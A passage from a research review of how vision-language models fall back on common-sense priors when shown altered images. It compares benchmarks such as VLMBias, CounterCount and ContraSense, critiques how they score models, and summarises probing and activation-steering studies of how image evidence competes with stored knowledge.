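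The models' errors were also more often the commonsense option for attributes (88% on average) than for counts (63%). GPT-5.4 made 52 counting errors on odd pictures, and in 24 of them it gave a number other than the usual one. A model that calls a blue banana yellow is very probably answering from common sense, but one that gives the wrong number of fingers has often just miscounted.

### Questions that favour one answer

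Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on odd pictures than on ordinary ones in the yes/no form, but a tendency to answer "no" could explain this. In every yes/no example that Chen and colleagues print, the correct answer is "no" for the odd picture and "yes" for the ordinary one. If the whole set follows this pattern, a model that tends to say "no" gains points on odd pictures and loses them on ordinary ones, so it appears unaffected by its priors. Chen and colleagues suggest that such caution may have shrunk Gemini's drop. Gemini's score on ordinary pictures, 87.7%, was the lowest of the eight models.

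Averaging a model's two scores roughly cancels out a lean towards "no", which lowers one score about as much as it raises the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro still comes first on this measure, with 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 comes last, with 78.5%. Gemini's lead is therefore probably real, but its negative drop does not show that it answers without relying on priors. Its 7.3-point drop on multiple-choice questions, where it cannot lean towards "no", is a better guide to that reliance.

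The same flaw could also make a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked look as if it had a strong prior, because "yes" is always the commonsense answer in these examples. Asking each question both ways, as ROME does, would distinguish a tendency to agree from a strong prior. For the teeth, that would mean also asking whether the mouth has 3 rows and not 2.

Another problem is that some of the multiple-choice questions give the oddity away. One asks "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" and offers "Both hands have 5 fingers" as an option. The question is a hint for the odd picture, but its premise is false for the ordinary one, so a model that follows the premise will pick an abnormal hand. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model with written reasoning chose the same answer, a right hand with six fingers, for both pictures. This was scored as correct for the odd picture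 and wrong for the ordinary one, although the model gave no sign of telling them apart. Questions like this make the drop look smaller, so the 25.7-point average may understate how much the models rely on priors when the question doesn't hint at an oddity.

### Larger models and written reasoning

Chen and colleagues also compared Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. The "Instruct" versions normally answer directly, and the "Thinking" versions write out their reasoning first. The percentages in the table combine both question forms.

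| Size (parameters) | Instruct: ordinary | Instruct: odd | Thinking: ordinary | Thinking: odd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 80.8 | 36.2 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 4 billion | 90.5 | 43.2 | 93.8 | 51.2 |
| 8 billion | 93.7 | 43.5 | 94.5 | 51.5 |
| 32 billion | 93.0 | 50.8 | 94.2 | 58.4 |

Among the Instruct models, going from 2 to 32 billion parameters raised accuracy by nearly 15 points on odd pictures and 12 points on ordinary ones, so the gap between the two shrank only from 44.7 to 42.2 points. The larger models were better at the task overall but relied on common sense almost as much as the smaller ones.

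Reasoning helped more than model size did. The smallest Thinking model did better on odd pictures than the largest Instruct model. But at 32 billion parameters, reasoning raised accuracy on odd pictures only in multiple choice, from 46% to 60%. Accuracy on yes/no questions stayed at about 56%. At 8 billion, the Thinking model made fewer multiple-choice errors than the Instruct model, but a larger share of its errors matched common sense (89% against 79%).

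A model can also repeat its mistake in its reasoning. When shown a picture in which one hand has six fingers, several of the Thinking models wrote that they were counting the fingers, reported five on each hand, and answered accordingly. Their text reads like a careful check, but nothing in it suggests that they got new evidence from the picture.

### Choosing an answer and describing the picture

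The answer format can change the result even more than reasoning does. *Seeing vs. Believing* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAIT, a set of 400 generated pictures with the usual roles reversed, such as a rabbit chasing a tiger or a bear cub bottle-feeding a zookeeper. The model chooses between two sentences that differ only in who does what to whom.

People chose correctly 94.8% of the time, in under four seconds on average. Grok 4.3 scored 89.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 88.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 86.3% and GPT-5.4 80.5%. Eight open models that answered directly scored between 33% and 48%. Guessing would get about half of the 400 questions right, and 33% is much too far below that to be bad luck, so the weakest of these models must have been systematically choosing the ordinary sentence, although the paper describes the eight models' scores as chance level.

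Ling and colleagues also had each model describe the picture before it had seen the two sentences. Three strong models then chose a sentence from the description alone. When the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model chose for itself, it was right 38% of the time. When the judges chose from its descriptions, they were right 76% of the time. Suppose that a judge could do no better than toss a coin whenever a description left the roles unclear. Then at least half of the descriptions must have had the reversed roles right:

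0.52 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76

In many cases, then, the model could describe what the picture showed but picked the ordinary sentence when offered it alongside the accurate one. This is also some of the better evidence on free descriptions, because the model produced them before it was given any hint about which detail mattered.

The strongest models instead scored higher when they chose between the two sentences themselves than through their descriptions. Grok 4.3 scored 89% by choosing and 79% through its descriptions, and GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 78%. The two sentences probably helped by drawing attention to the roles, which a description can leave vague. Forced choice can therefore underestimate how much weak models notice in an image and overestimate how much strong models do.

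CAIT has no matched ordinary images, so the stranger sentence is always correct. A model could score 100% by picking it every time without looking at the picture. The human participants answered the questions in sequence and could have noticed the pattern after a few. A strong model sees each question separately, but it might still guess that a sentence about a rabbit chasing a tiger would only be there if the picture showed one.

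Reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's score from 38% to 64%, and a longer structured prompt raised it to 75%. The structured prompt includes a hint, an instruction to consider uncommon possibilities. Reasoning also produced a new kind of error. Given a picture meant to show a toy mouse swatting a cat, Gemma 3 12B rejected the correct sentence on the grounds that a toy cannot swat anything.

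### Stating the usual fact, and showing both pictures

A prompt can also push a model towards the prior. *Seeing What Is Actually There* introduces PriVE-Bench, a benchmark of 1,469 altered pictures whose prompts mention the usual fact before asking about the image. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on the originals to 46.7% on the altered pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. For both models, about 96% of the wrong answers on altered pictures matched the prior. The researchers call this a stress test, and the results should be read that way, because a user who asks how many wings a bird has does not usually begin by saying that birds have two.

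The pictures also vary in how much they depend on everyday expectations. Some show animals with missing parts. Others are brain scans in which the researchers replaced the tumour region with the same region from a different type of scan. A model needs some knowledge of radiology to notice anything wrong in these scans, so a failure may reflect missing knowledge more than a reliance on prior expectations.

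In a further test, the models saw the original and the altered picture together, without being told which was which. Accuracy rose for seven of the eight models, by 7.8 points for GPT-5 but by less than a point for Claude Sonnet 4, and fell by 8 points for Gemma 3 12B. Comparing two pictures makes a change easier to find, but it is also a more complicated task.

The better of two aids, cropping or magnifying the altered region, raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 11.8 points and GPT-5's by 4.5, while none of the six open models gained more than half a point. For Claude, at least, part of the problem seems to have been seeing the detail or attending to it. The researchers knew where the alteration was, so cropping also showed the model where to look. A user with an unfamiliar picture could not provide that help.

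### ContraSense: six answers that all have to be right

ContraSense, which Lin and colleagues published in November 2026, reports a wider gap between models and people. People scored 96.04%, and GPT-4.1, the best of eight models, scored 60.03%. The scenes break expectations in five ways. An object may be in the wrong setting (a boat in a bathroom), have the wrong attribute (a black banana), be the wrong size (a cat larger than a building) or be in a state that contradicts its nature (a burning ice cube). The scene may also be physically impossible (a glass of water floating in mid-air).

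The paper gives 4,698 as the number of both pictures and questions, but there were almost certainly 783 pictures with six questions each. Every score in its main comparison is a multiple of 1/783, and 783 times 6 is 4,698.

The score needs careful reading, because a model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. If GPT-4.1's errors were independent and equally likely on every question, its accuracy on a single question would be the sixth root of its score:

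0.6003^(1/6) ≈ 0.92

By the same calculation, people answer about 99% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1's 86.08% on the ordinary pictures becomes 97.5% per question, so the drop of 26 points shrinks to about 6. Real errors may well cluster on difficult pictures, and then the accuracy per question would be lower than 92%. It could not be higher than about 93%, because each failed picture has at least one wrong answer.

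Most of the questions are about plain facts, so an average of 92% would not mean that GPT-4.1 handles oddities well. Lin and colleagues also hand-picked a set of questions whose answers directly contradict what usually occurs together. GPT-4.1 answered 45% of these correctly, and the other models between 32% and 43%. This set's difficulty depends on the researchers' choices, but the set tests reliance on priors more directly than the main score does.

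The comparison with ordinary pictures also has a weakness, because the two sets differ in some of their questions as well as their scenes. One question in the odd set asks the model to identify the anomaly, and the ordinary set replaces it with a common-sense question. Models still answered that common-sense question correctly about 95% of the time when the pictures were replaced with visual noise, so one of the six ordinary questions barely tests whether they use the image.

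If GPT-4.1 had also been guaranteed a correct answer to one of the six questions about the odd pictures, it would have needed to get only five right and would have scored about 65% instead of 60%, again assuming independent errors. So the guaranteed answer accounts for roughly 5 of the 26 points in the gap. The researchers also replaced the question about whether an object is counter-intuitive with one about its function, which may have widened the gap further.

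GPT-4.1's score barely changed when the researchers shrank the pictures, so poor resolution does not seem to explain its errors. But Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 54% to under 9% at 64 by 64 pixels. GPT-4.1 was weakest on objects in contradictory states, at 45%, and scored between 59% and 62% on each of the other four kinds of oddity.

Two details of the procedure could also have affected the ranking. GPT-4.1 wrote the original questions, which may have given it an advantage even though people corrected them afterwards. The scoring program also recorded option A whenever it could not read an answer. Most of the models chose A too often and avoided E, and this scoring rule may have caused some of the extra A answers.

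### How old the tested models are

The results of these studies can be less current than their publication dates suggest. ContraSense appeared in November 2026, but the newest closed model in its comparison, GPT-4.1, dates from 2025. The newest systems in the CDH-Bench and CAIT results are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.3. None of the studies described here tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026.

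The results of *VLM Reality Check* deserve little weight, though they appear to show steady progress. It reports average drops between original and altered pictures of 6.9 points for GPT-5.2, 7.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 8.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 14.7 for GPT-4o. But its alterations include mirroring a picture and swapping its background, which need not contradict any expectation. Its figures also conflict. In one table, the average drop on counting questions after an object is removed is 38.7 points across all models, while in another no single model drops by more than 25.3.

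On CDH-Bench's multiple-choice questions about odd pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 82% and the older, smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66%. But GPT-5.4, which is also newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored only 59%. A later release date alone is therefore not a good reason to assume that a model has stopped answering from common sense.

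## Counting the parts of familiar things that have been altered

CDH-Bench questions give the ordinary answer alongside the correct one, so a model may pick the ordinary answer partly because it appears in the question. "How many legs does this animal have?" contains no number, so a model that answers "four" about a five-legged dog either relied on its own expectation or miscounted.

Vo and colleagues built their benchmark, VLMBias, on neutral questions like this one. They posted it in 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it for 2026. Counting has two other advantages over yes/no questions. A blind guess is rarely right, and a wrong number shows whether the model gave the usual answer, such as "four" for a dog's legs, or made some other error, such as "six". The bias rate measures the first kind of error as a share of all answers on altered images.

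The researchers also kept names out of their questions. They asked about "stylized curves" instead of Nike swooshes, and called a Sudoku grid "this puzzle". When they put the names back for two models, average accuracy fell from 18.4% to 13.7%. The largest drop was on chess pieces, where o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 44% to 16%.

### Seven subjects, each with a small change

VLMBias has 464 pictures, each in three sizes. To make the animal pictures, the researchers had o4-mini list 100 well-known species and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash draw each one from the side. They then had Gemini try four times per animal to add one leg. People rejected pictures with the wrong number of legs or an unclear leg, and kept one picture per animal. This left 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals.

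Image generators are also strongly biased toward familiar designs, which made the logos difficult to produce. Gemini often drew the usual four rings when asked for an Audi with five. The researchers therefore generated the altered car logos separately and placed them on pictures of cars by hand. They used code to draw the flags, boards, illusions and grids.

In the patterned grids, the number of dots or tally marks in each cell rises towards the centre, except in one cell that breaks the pattern. Unlike with the other subjects, no model could have learned from the web what that cell should contain, so its expectation comes from the rest of the picture.

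The table gives averages over five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change | Images, all sizes | Accuracy (%) | Bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | One leg added | 273 | 2.12 | 94.14 |
| Car and shoe logos | Different number of rings, points, stripes or curves | 207 | 6.13 | 92.99 |
| Flags | One star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.25 | 88.92 |
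| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25 | 67.92 |
| Game boards | One row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.26 | 93.45 |
| Optical illusions | Half redrawn so that the usual answer is wrong | 396 | 50.87 | 49.05 |
| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44 | 43.45 |
| Average of the seven | | | 17.05 | 75.70 |

The same models correctly answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures. They could identify the subjects and give the usual number of parts for each, though they could have given those numbers from memory without counting. On the altered pictures, the best model, o4-mini, scored 20.25%, and the worst, GPT-4.1, scored 13.88%.

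Including the illusions raises the average accuracy and lowers the average bias rate. Half of the illusion pictures are unaltered, and the illusion questions are yes/no, so guessing would score about 50%. Without the illusions, average accuracy is 11.4% and the average bias rate is 80.1%.

Some altered parts are also small. The models correctly answered 0.4% of questions about car logos and 17.6% of those about shoe logos, which take up more of the picture. But enlarging the image from 384 to 1,152 pixels raised average accuracy by only about 3 points, so low resolution is not the main cause of the errors.

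The researchers also asked yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models were right on all the unaltered pictures but on only 25.11% of the altered ones, about half the score expected from guessing. This is weaker evidence than the counts because, as in CDH-Bench, a tendency to say "yes" would lower the score, and because a dog with an extra leg is arguably still a four-legged kind of animal. Another test avoids the second problem by showing the original and altered animals side by side and asking whether both have the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" only 11.76% of the time.

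### What changes the answer

The researchers then varied the pictures, the instructions and the models to find the cause of the errors. The baseline for each score is the original 17.05% unless the table gives a different one.

| Variation | Possible cause it tests | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background removed | Familiar surroundings prompt the usual answer | 38.14 |
| Told to ignore prior knowledge and use only what is visible | The model misunderstands the task | 18.92 |
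| Told to double-check its answer | The model is careless | 19.75 |
| Subject's name printed above the picture | Naming the subject strengthens the prior | 12.56 |
| o4-mini with tools for cropping and zooming, largest images only | The model does not look closely enough | 25.08 (23.18 without tools) |
| Three models trained to point at objects | The model does not locate each part | 36.02 |

Removing the background had the largest effect on the five original models. The researchers had seen a hint of this while designing the benchmark, when o4-mini correctly counted four stripes on an altered Adidas logo on a plain white background. They put the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder.

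Accuracy rose by 21 points when the background was gone, but the bias rate fell by almost 41, from 75.70% to 35.12%. The remaining answers, which were wrong in some other way, therefore became much more common:

before: 100 − 17.05 − 75.70 = 7.25%

after: 100 − 38.14 − 35.12 = 26.74%

The models had relied on the surroundings to answer, and they often miscounted when the surroundings were removed. The test also changes two things at once, because cutting out a logo both removes the car and leaves less of the picture to search.

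A hint had a similar effect on o4-mini. The researchers showed it a four-legged and a five-legged animal, both correctly labelled, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Its bias rate on animals fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy reached only 8.3%, so nearly four-fifths of its answers were other wrong numbers. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same hint, but that gain is harder to interpret because "five" is an obvious guess after such a hint.

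For models that reason before answering, accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, then declined, while the bias rate kept falling. Vo and colleagues call the decline overthinking, but models may write more on the questions that are hardest for them. o3 wrote no reasoning in 36% of cases.

Image tools helped little overall, partly because o4-mini used them on only 30% of the questions. It scored 51.6% on those questions, but they may have been easier because the model selected them itself. It scored only 8.3% on the animals, even with the tools.

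The models trained to point did much better on animals. Moondream, with only 2 billion parameters, marks the position of each leg, and the researchers counted the marks. It scored 74% on the altered animals. Two larger models, both called Molmo, could answer with or without pointing, and scored 83% and 90% when they pointed. The extra legs are therefore clear enough for a small model to find. But Moondream scored under 2% on game boards and zero on patterned grids, so pointing does not work for every kind of image. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting also helped little, raising the five models' average on animals from 2.12% to 2.80%.

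### A linear probe for the fifth leg

A model that answers "four" may never have registered the extra leg. Vo and colleagues tested this with a linear probe, a very simple classifier trained on the numbers inside a model. The researchers averaged the image encoder's output for all the patches of a picture into a single list of 1,152 numbers. The probe multiplies each number (x) by a weight (w), and adds up the results and a constant (b):

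score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁₅₂x₁₁₅₂ + b

The probe answers "five legs" if the score is above zero and "four legs" if it is below. Training adjusts only the weights and the constant, not the encoder. The probe can only compute a weighted sum and add a constant, so if it succeeds on new pictures, the encoder's output must already separate the two groups in a way that such a simple calculation can detect.

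The experiment used the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model, whose language decoder has half a billion parameters. The probe, trained on 5,598 pictures of mammals, was right on 95.26% of 696 others. The complete model scored 49.71% on the same task, about chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. A probe on the decoder's last layer still scored 89.08%, so most of the information reached the end of the model but did not determine its answer.

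Vo and colleagues conclude that the language decoder overrides what the encoder detects, but another of their results complicates this. When they repeated the test with plain rectangles, the probe distinguished four from five with 99.42% accuracy, while the complete model's accuracy was 65.52%. No common knowledge makes four rectangles more likely than five, so this model evidently makes poor use of the encoder's output even without a strong prior. The prior therefore explains only part of its difficulty in counting legs.

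The probe may also have learned to recognise traces of editing, because the five-legged animals probably went through an extra round of it. The result comes from one small open model, so it is only indirect evidence about GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose encoders outside researchers cannot examine.

### CounterCount: smaller numbers and more subjects

Some VLMBias questions involve large numbers, such as the 19 lines on each side of a Go board, and a model could get these wrong because it counts badly. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) kept most counts small. They first posted the paper in May 2026 and later added newer models.

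The benchmark has 554 matched pairs of pictures covering 379 subjects, from rabbits and cars to flags and cartoon characters. An image generator made an ordinary version and then changed the number of one part, giving a rabbit four ears or a car six wheels. People checked every pair. Each question names the subject and the part and offers four numbers, including the true count and the usual one. The researchers also asked the questions without options.

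Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. On altered pictures, 39.1% of their answers were the usual number and 11.4% were another wrong number, so about 77% of the errors were the usual number. The answer options did not cause the low accuracy, which was 46.8% without them. People scored 98.9% on the ordinary pictures and 97.5% on the altered ones. The human scores are based on majority votes of 25 annotators, who had all passed a trial in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect alterations.

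Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Among the models highlighted in the paper, the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, an open model, did best on altered pictures, at 64.6%. The researchers turned off reasoning for these tests, so Sonnet 5 may count more accurately with it on.

The models wrongly gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of the pictures with parts removed, compared with 22 to 36% of those with parts added. Missing objects were also the hardest faults to find in *CAVE*. Plain counting ability mattered too, as accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the true count was two to 20% when it was seven or more.

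The two benchmarks found different effects of model size. VLMBias tested two sizes each of Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL, and the larger model had the higher bias rate in both families. In *CounterCount*, larger models within a family generally did better on altered pictures and had lower bias rates, except in Gemma 3. *CounterCount* covers more families, so the VLMBias result does not establish a general rule.

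Alzahrani and colleagues tried several ways to reduce the errors, and each helped only a little:

| Change | Gain on altered pictures (points) |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 |
| Warning that some images are digitally altered | 4.3 |
| Turning on reasoning (four models) | 3.8 |
| Boosting the model's attention to the relevant parts (14 open models) | 3.3 |

The last gain comes from changing how much weight the models give to different patches, without adding any information, so it is some evidence that the models had information they were not using. However, the gain is based on the best of 12 settings for each model, which makes it look larger than it would with a single fixed setting.

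Replacing a name such as "parrot" with "animal" made almost no difference, although naming the subject had lowered accuracy in VLMBias. This is probably because a parrot is easy to recognise in a picture, so its name adds no information.

### Semantic fixation: the same picture with a different rule

Altering a picture changes the visual evidence, and the altered part may be hard to see. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, April 2026) instead keeps the picture the same and changes the rule for interpreting it. It looks for semantic fixation, a tendency to keep the familiar interpretation even when the prompt specifies another.

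Alam's benchmark, VLM-Fix, has 300 finished boards from each of four games: tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, Reversi and Dots and Boxes. The prompt gives either the standard rule or its reverse, under which three in a row loses tic-tac-toe. The model must name the winner or the loser. Fourteen models averaged 67.1% under the standard rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

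The boards are identical, so harder pictures cannot explain this gap. The wording seems to matter much more. When Alam replaced "winner" and "loser" with the made-up labels KAP and POM, accuracy under the reversed rules rose to 63.1%, and the gap shrank to about 2 points. When Alam added to the prompt that KAP meant a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one, accuracy fell back to 53.5%.

The gap also appeared when Alam supplied the boards as text without any picture (69.2% against 58.6%). VLM-Fix is therefore mainly evidence about how models handle familiar words, and it doesn't show a prior overriding something odd in an image. The models also read the boards poorly. When asked directly which player had three in a row, or which had more pieces, they were right only about 70% of the time.

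A second experiment applied the same idea to four VLMBias subjects: animals, logos, flags and game boards. Alam turned the pictures upside down and replaced the object's name with the label ITEM. Together, the changes raised average accuracy from 11.6% to 20.7% and lowered the bias rate from 76.7% to 58.9%. All 14 models improved. On animals, average accuracy rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. Part of the gain may come from clearer instructions, because the new prompt's wording, "the visible legs in this image", can't be read as a question about the species.

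These tests also score models newer than the original five on VLMBias. Vo and colleagues had already added GPT-5, which scored 30.72% across all seven subjects, with 84.72% on chess pieces and 4.76% on animals. On Alam's four subjects, GPT-5.2 scored 20.2% with the original pictures and questions and 32.0% with both changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 6.9% to 17.3%. On animals alone, the changes raised GPT-5.2's score from 4.6% to 39.9%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from late 2025, so these results are weak evidence about models released a year later.

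Training on a similar task helped mainly with counting legs. Alam trained two small Qwen2.5-VL models to count the legs of simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. After training on worked answers, the 3-billion-parameter model improved from zero to 34.6% on the VLMBias animals, and the 7-billion-parameter model from zero to 21.8%. Their gains on other subjects were smaller and less consistent.

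### Is "four" a reasonable answer?

Five-legged dogs are extremely rare, and something that looks like a fifth leg is usually a tail, a shadow or part of another dog. The odds calculation at the start of this report implies that a model with only moderately good evidence of a fifth leg should answer "four". On this view, VLMBias marks sensible judgement as wrong because the test is filled with cases that almost never occur.

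Whether that is right depends on how clear the pictures are, and people find them clear. Vo and colleagues showed 78 participants ten pictures of animals each, half of them altered. Participants counted the legs correctly on 50% of the altered pictures when they saw each one for 0.2 seconds, 70% at half a second, 83% at one second and 94% at two. The paper's conclusion gives the range as about 45 to 96%. Participants gave the usual number of legs 34% of the time at 0.2 seconds but only 5% of the time at two seconds, so people too fall back on expectation when they cannot see well.

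The comparison somewhat favours people because they chose from a list of answers and could soon tell that many of the animals were odd. Even so, the human scores show that the extra legs are clear enough to count.

The probe is weaker support than its 95.26% suggests. If its errors are split evenly between four-legged and five-legged animals, a verdict of "five" multiplies the odds of five legs by about 20:

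0.9526 / 0.0474 ≈ 20

Starting from odds of 1 to 999, four legs would still be about 50 times as likely as five, so a reasoner with no other evidence should ignore the probe and answer "four". But those are probably the wrong starting odds. They should reflect how often an animal has an unusual number of legs when somebody asks for a count, and people rarely ask how many legs an ordinary dog has.

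Removing the background more than doubled accuracy, even though it added nothing to the picture, so the models could often count the parts when the surroundings no longer suggested an answer. This shows that the models' expectations affected their answers, but not that those expectations were unreasonable. A sensible person who no longer knew that a logo belonged to Audi would also stop expecting four rings.

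Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and use only what was visible raised accuracy by less than 2 points. A model that answered "four" because it took the question to be about dogs in general should have changed its answer after that instruction. Changing "How many legs does this animal have?" to "Count the legs of this animal" also made little difference. Across all seven subjects, the five models averaged 16.45% with the first kind of wording and 17.65% with the second.

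The objection is strongest for ordinary pictures, where the prior prevents mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that 16 worked examples raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's counting accuracy by 32.6 points on altered animals but lowered it by 7.0 points on ordinary ones. If p is the share of altered pictures in a collection, the examples improve overall accuracy only when the gain outweighs the loss:

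32.6 × p > 7.0 × (1 − p), so p > 0.18

This model would make fewer mistakes without the examples on a collection with fewer than about 18% altered pictures. It is therefore reasonable to let the model rely on its prior when labelling everyday photographs, but not when inspecting products for missing parts, where the user needs it to catch the rare odd picture.

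## Measurements inside the model: how sight and expectation compete

The linear probe by Vo and colleagues could detect a fifth leg from the internal activations of a small model that nearly always answered "four". A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it to answer. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

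### Reading activations and changing them

The models described here process the picture and the question in a language decoder with 24 to 80 layers. At every layer, the decoder has a list of numbers, called activations, for each position in the input, which is either an image patch or a word-piece. Two kinds of component update these lists. Attention heads copy information between positions, for example from an image patch to the last word of the question, and give each position a weight that sets how much they copy from it. MLP blocks (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time, and research on text-only models links them to storing facts. The model computes its next word from the activations at the last position.

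The logit lens, also called early decoding, shows roughly which word would score highest if the model stopped at a middle layer. Researchers take the last position's activations from that layer and apply the model's final step, which turns activations into a score for every word.

These readings give only correlations. Some activations may always be high when a picture shows five legs, yet later layers may not use them. If a researcher changes only those activations and the model's answer changes, the activations must affect the answer. Researchers can make such changes in several ways. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another, such as from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, and steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations.

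*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used both kinds of evidence. Probes could read the number of black stones in a picture from the image encoder's output. The researchers then hid the patches for one to five stones from the model's attention. If the model counts from those patches, its count should fall by the number of stones hidden. They concluded that the model does count from them.

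Correcting a model's answer by changing its activations does not show that the model already had the right answer. In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read the true number of objects, from one to nine, in four models. They then pushed the activations away from the pattern for the model's wrong answer and towards the pattern for the right one. This raised accuracy, while pushes in random directions lowered it. The activations therefore affect the count, but the researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction. The evidence that the models already had the right count comes from the probes. Because the pictures showed plain objects with no usual number, the results also suggest that a model can fail to use such information even when no expectation about the number conflicts with it.

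### A wolf howling at the sun

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* used pictures from WHOOPS! to test how image content competes with a model's stored knowledge. For each picture, GPT-4o wrote the start of a sentence, a set of ordinary endings and a set of endings that fit the odd picture. One picture shows a wolf howling at the sun, and its sentence begins "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT (7 billion parameters) gave "moon" a probability of 78%, and Gemma 3 (12 billion) gave it nearly 100%. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" 17% and "sun" 26%, while Gemma 3 gave "moon" 0.02% and "sun" 44%.

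The researchers dropped the items on which a model preferred the odd ending even without the picture, which left 436 for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3. With the picture, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the ordinary word on only 27% of its remaining items, and Gemma 3 on 24%. The comparison slightly favours the picture, because the researchers chose each model's most probable odd word with the picture but its most probable ordinary word without it. Even so, the picture clearly outweighed the expectation created by the sentences, which were written to invite the ordinary ending.

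The logit lens showed that attention blocks tended to favour the word that fit the picture and MLP blocks the ordinary word, most strongly in the upper layers. The researchers then selected the 20 attention heads that most favoured each word. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the word that fit the picture gave about 60% of their attention to the image, compared with just under 30% for the heads favouring the ordinary word and 22% for the average head.

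To test whether these heads affect the answer, the researchers changed their attention at the last position:

picture-side heads: attention to the image × (1 − λ)

knowledge-side heads: attention to the text × (1 + λ)

At λ = 0 nothing changes, and at λ = 1 the picture-side heads take nothing from the image. Raising λ made the ordinary word win more often, up to 74% of the time in LLaVA-NeXT and 83% in Gemma 3. A negative λ lowered LLaVA-NeXT's figure to 16%. Applying the same treatment to 100 random heads had no substantial effect, and neither did intervening on the last three MLP blocks.

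The effect is real, but the intervention is extreme. λ goes up to 3, where the formula multiplies the attention to the image by −2, so the heads subtract the image's contribution instead of leaving it out. The winning word was also often not the one the model would have written. At λ = 3, the ordinary word's average rank among all possible next words in LLaVA-NeXT fell from 3rd to 31st, so "moon" could rank above "sun" while many other words ranked above both.

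The researchers also argue that the picture-side heads deal specifically with conflicts. When they cut these heads' attention to the image, accuracy on ordinary yes/no questions about the objects in a picture stayed at 87% for LLaVA-NeXT and 84% for Gemma 3. But this control used a milder setting (λ = 1), and other heads may carry enough information to answer such simple questions.

The picture-side heads can also locate the odd part of an image. In a picture of surgery with oranges on the operating table, the model completed the sentence with "fruit" instead of "tissue", and these heads attended to the oranges. When the researchers blanked out the 10 to 30% of patches that the heads attended to most, LLaVA-NeXT chose the ordinary word much more often, levelling off at around 80% of cases. Blanking out random patches made little difference.

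On 20 pictures, the researchers outlined the odd object and compared the attention inside and outside the outline. The median inside-to-outside ratio was 4.4 for Gemma 3's picture-side heads and 1.7 for a standard method that measures how sensitive the answer is to each patch. For LLaVA-NeXT, the ratios were 2.1 and 1.9. The odd region evidently changed the models' answers, but this doesn't show that the models detected anything odd, because "sun" is simply the word that fits the picture.

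### Blue strawberries

WHOOPS! scenes vary in many ways at once, whereas Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *Pixels Versus Priors*, changed a single property of an object. For their dataset, Visual CounterFact, they collected pictures of 575 objects with well-known colours, each on a white background. They prompted LLaVA-NeXT for each object's colour, picked one of the five common colours it ranked least likely, and changed only the hue, so that a blue strawberry kept its texture and shading. A second set of 877 pictures reverses the relative sizes of two objects, for example by showing a fly bigger than a strawberry.

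Each picture comes with two questions, one about the image ("What color is this strawberry?") and one about the world ("What color are most strawberries?"). For a blue strawberry, the correct answers are "blue" and "red". The table gives the percentage of colour questions that each of three models, with about 7 billion parameters each, answered correctly.

| Model | "This", original colour | "This", recoloured | "Most", original colour | "Most", recoloured |
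|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

Recolouring lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points when the question was about the picture, and the errors were typically disagreements over similar shades, such as gold and orange. It lowered accuracy by about 40 points or more when the question was about the world, because the models often made the reverse of a prior-driven error and named the colour in the picture, although they had the right fact available.

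Golovanevsky and colleagues used early decoding to follow the answer from layer to layer. They describe a shift from the usual colour to the visible one in the middle and late layers, with frequent flips between the two. Their counts support the claim of frequent flips for LLaVA-NeXT, whose leading answer changed on 58% of the recoloured pictures under the "most" question, but the figure was only 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro.

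Their steering method uses the difference between the two questions. For each recoloured picture, they recorded the activations at the last position under both questions, and then averaged the differences:

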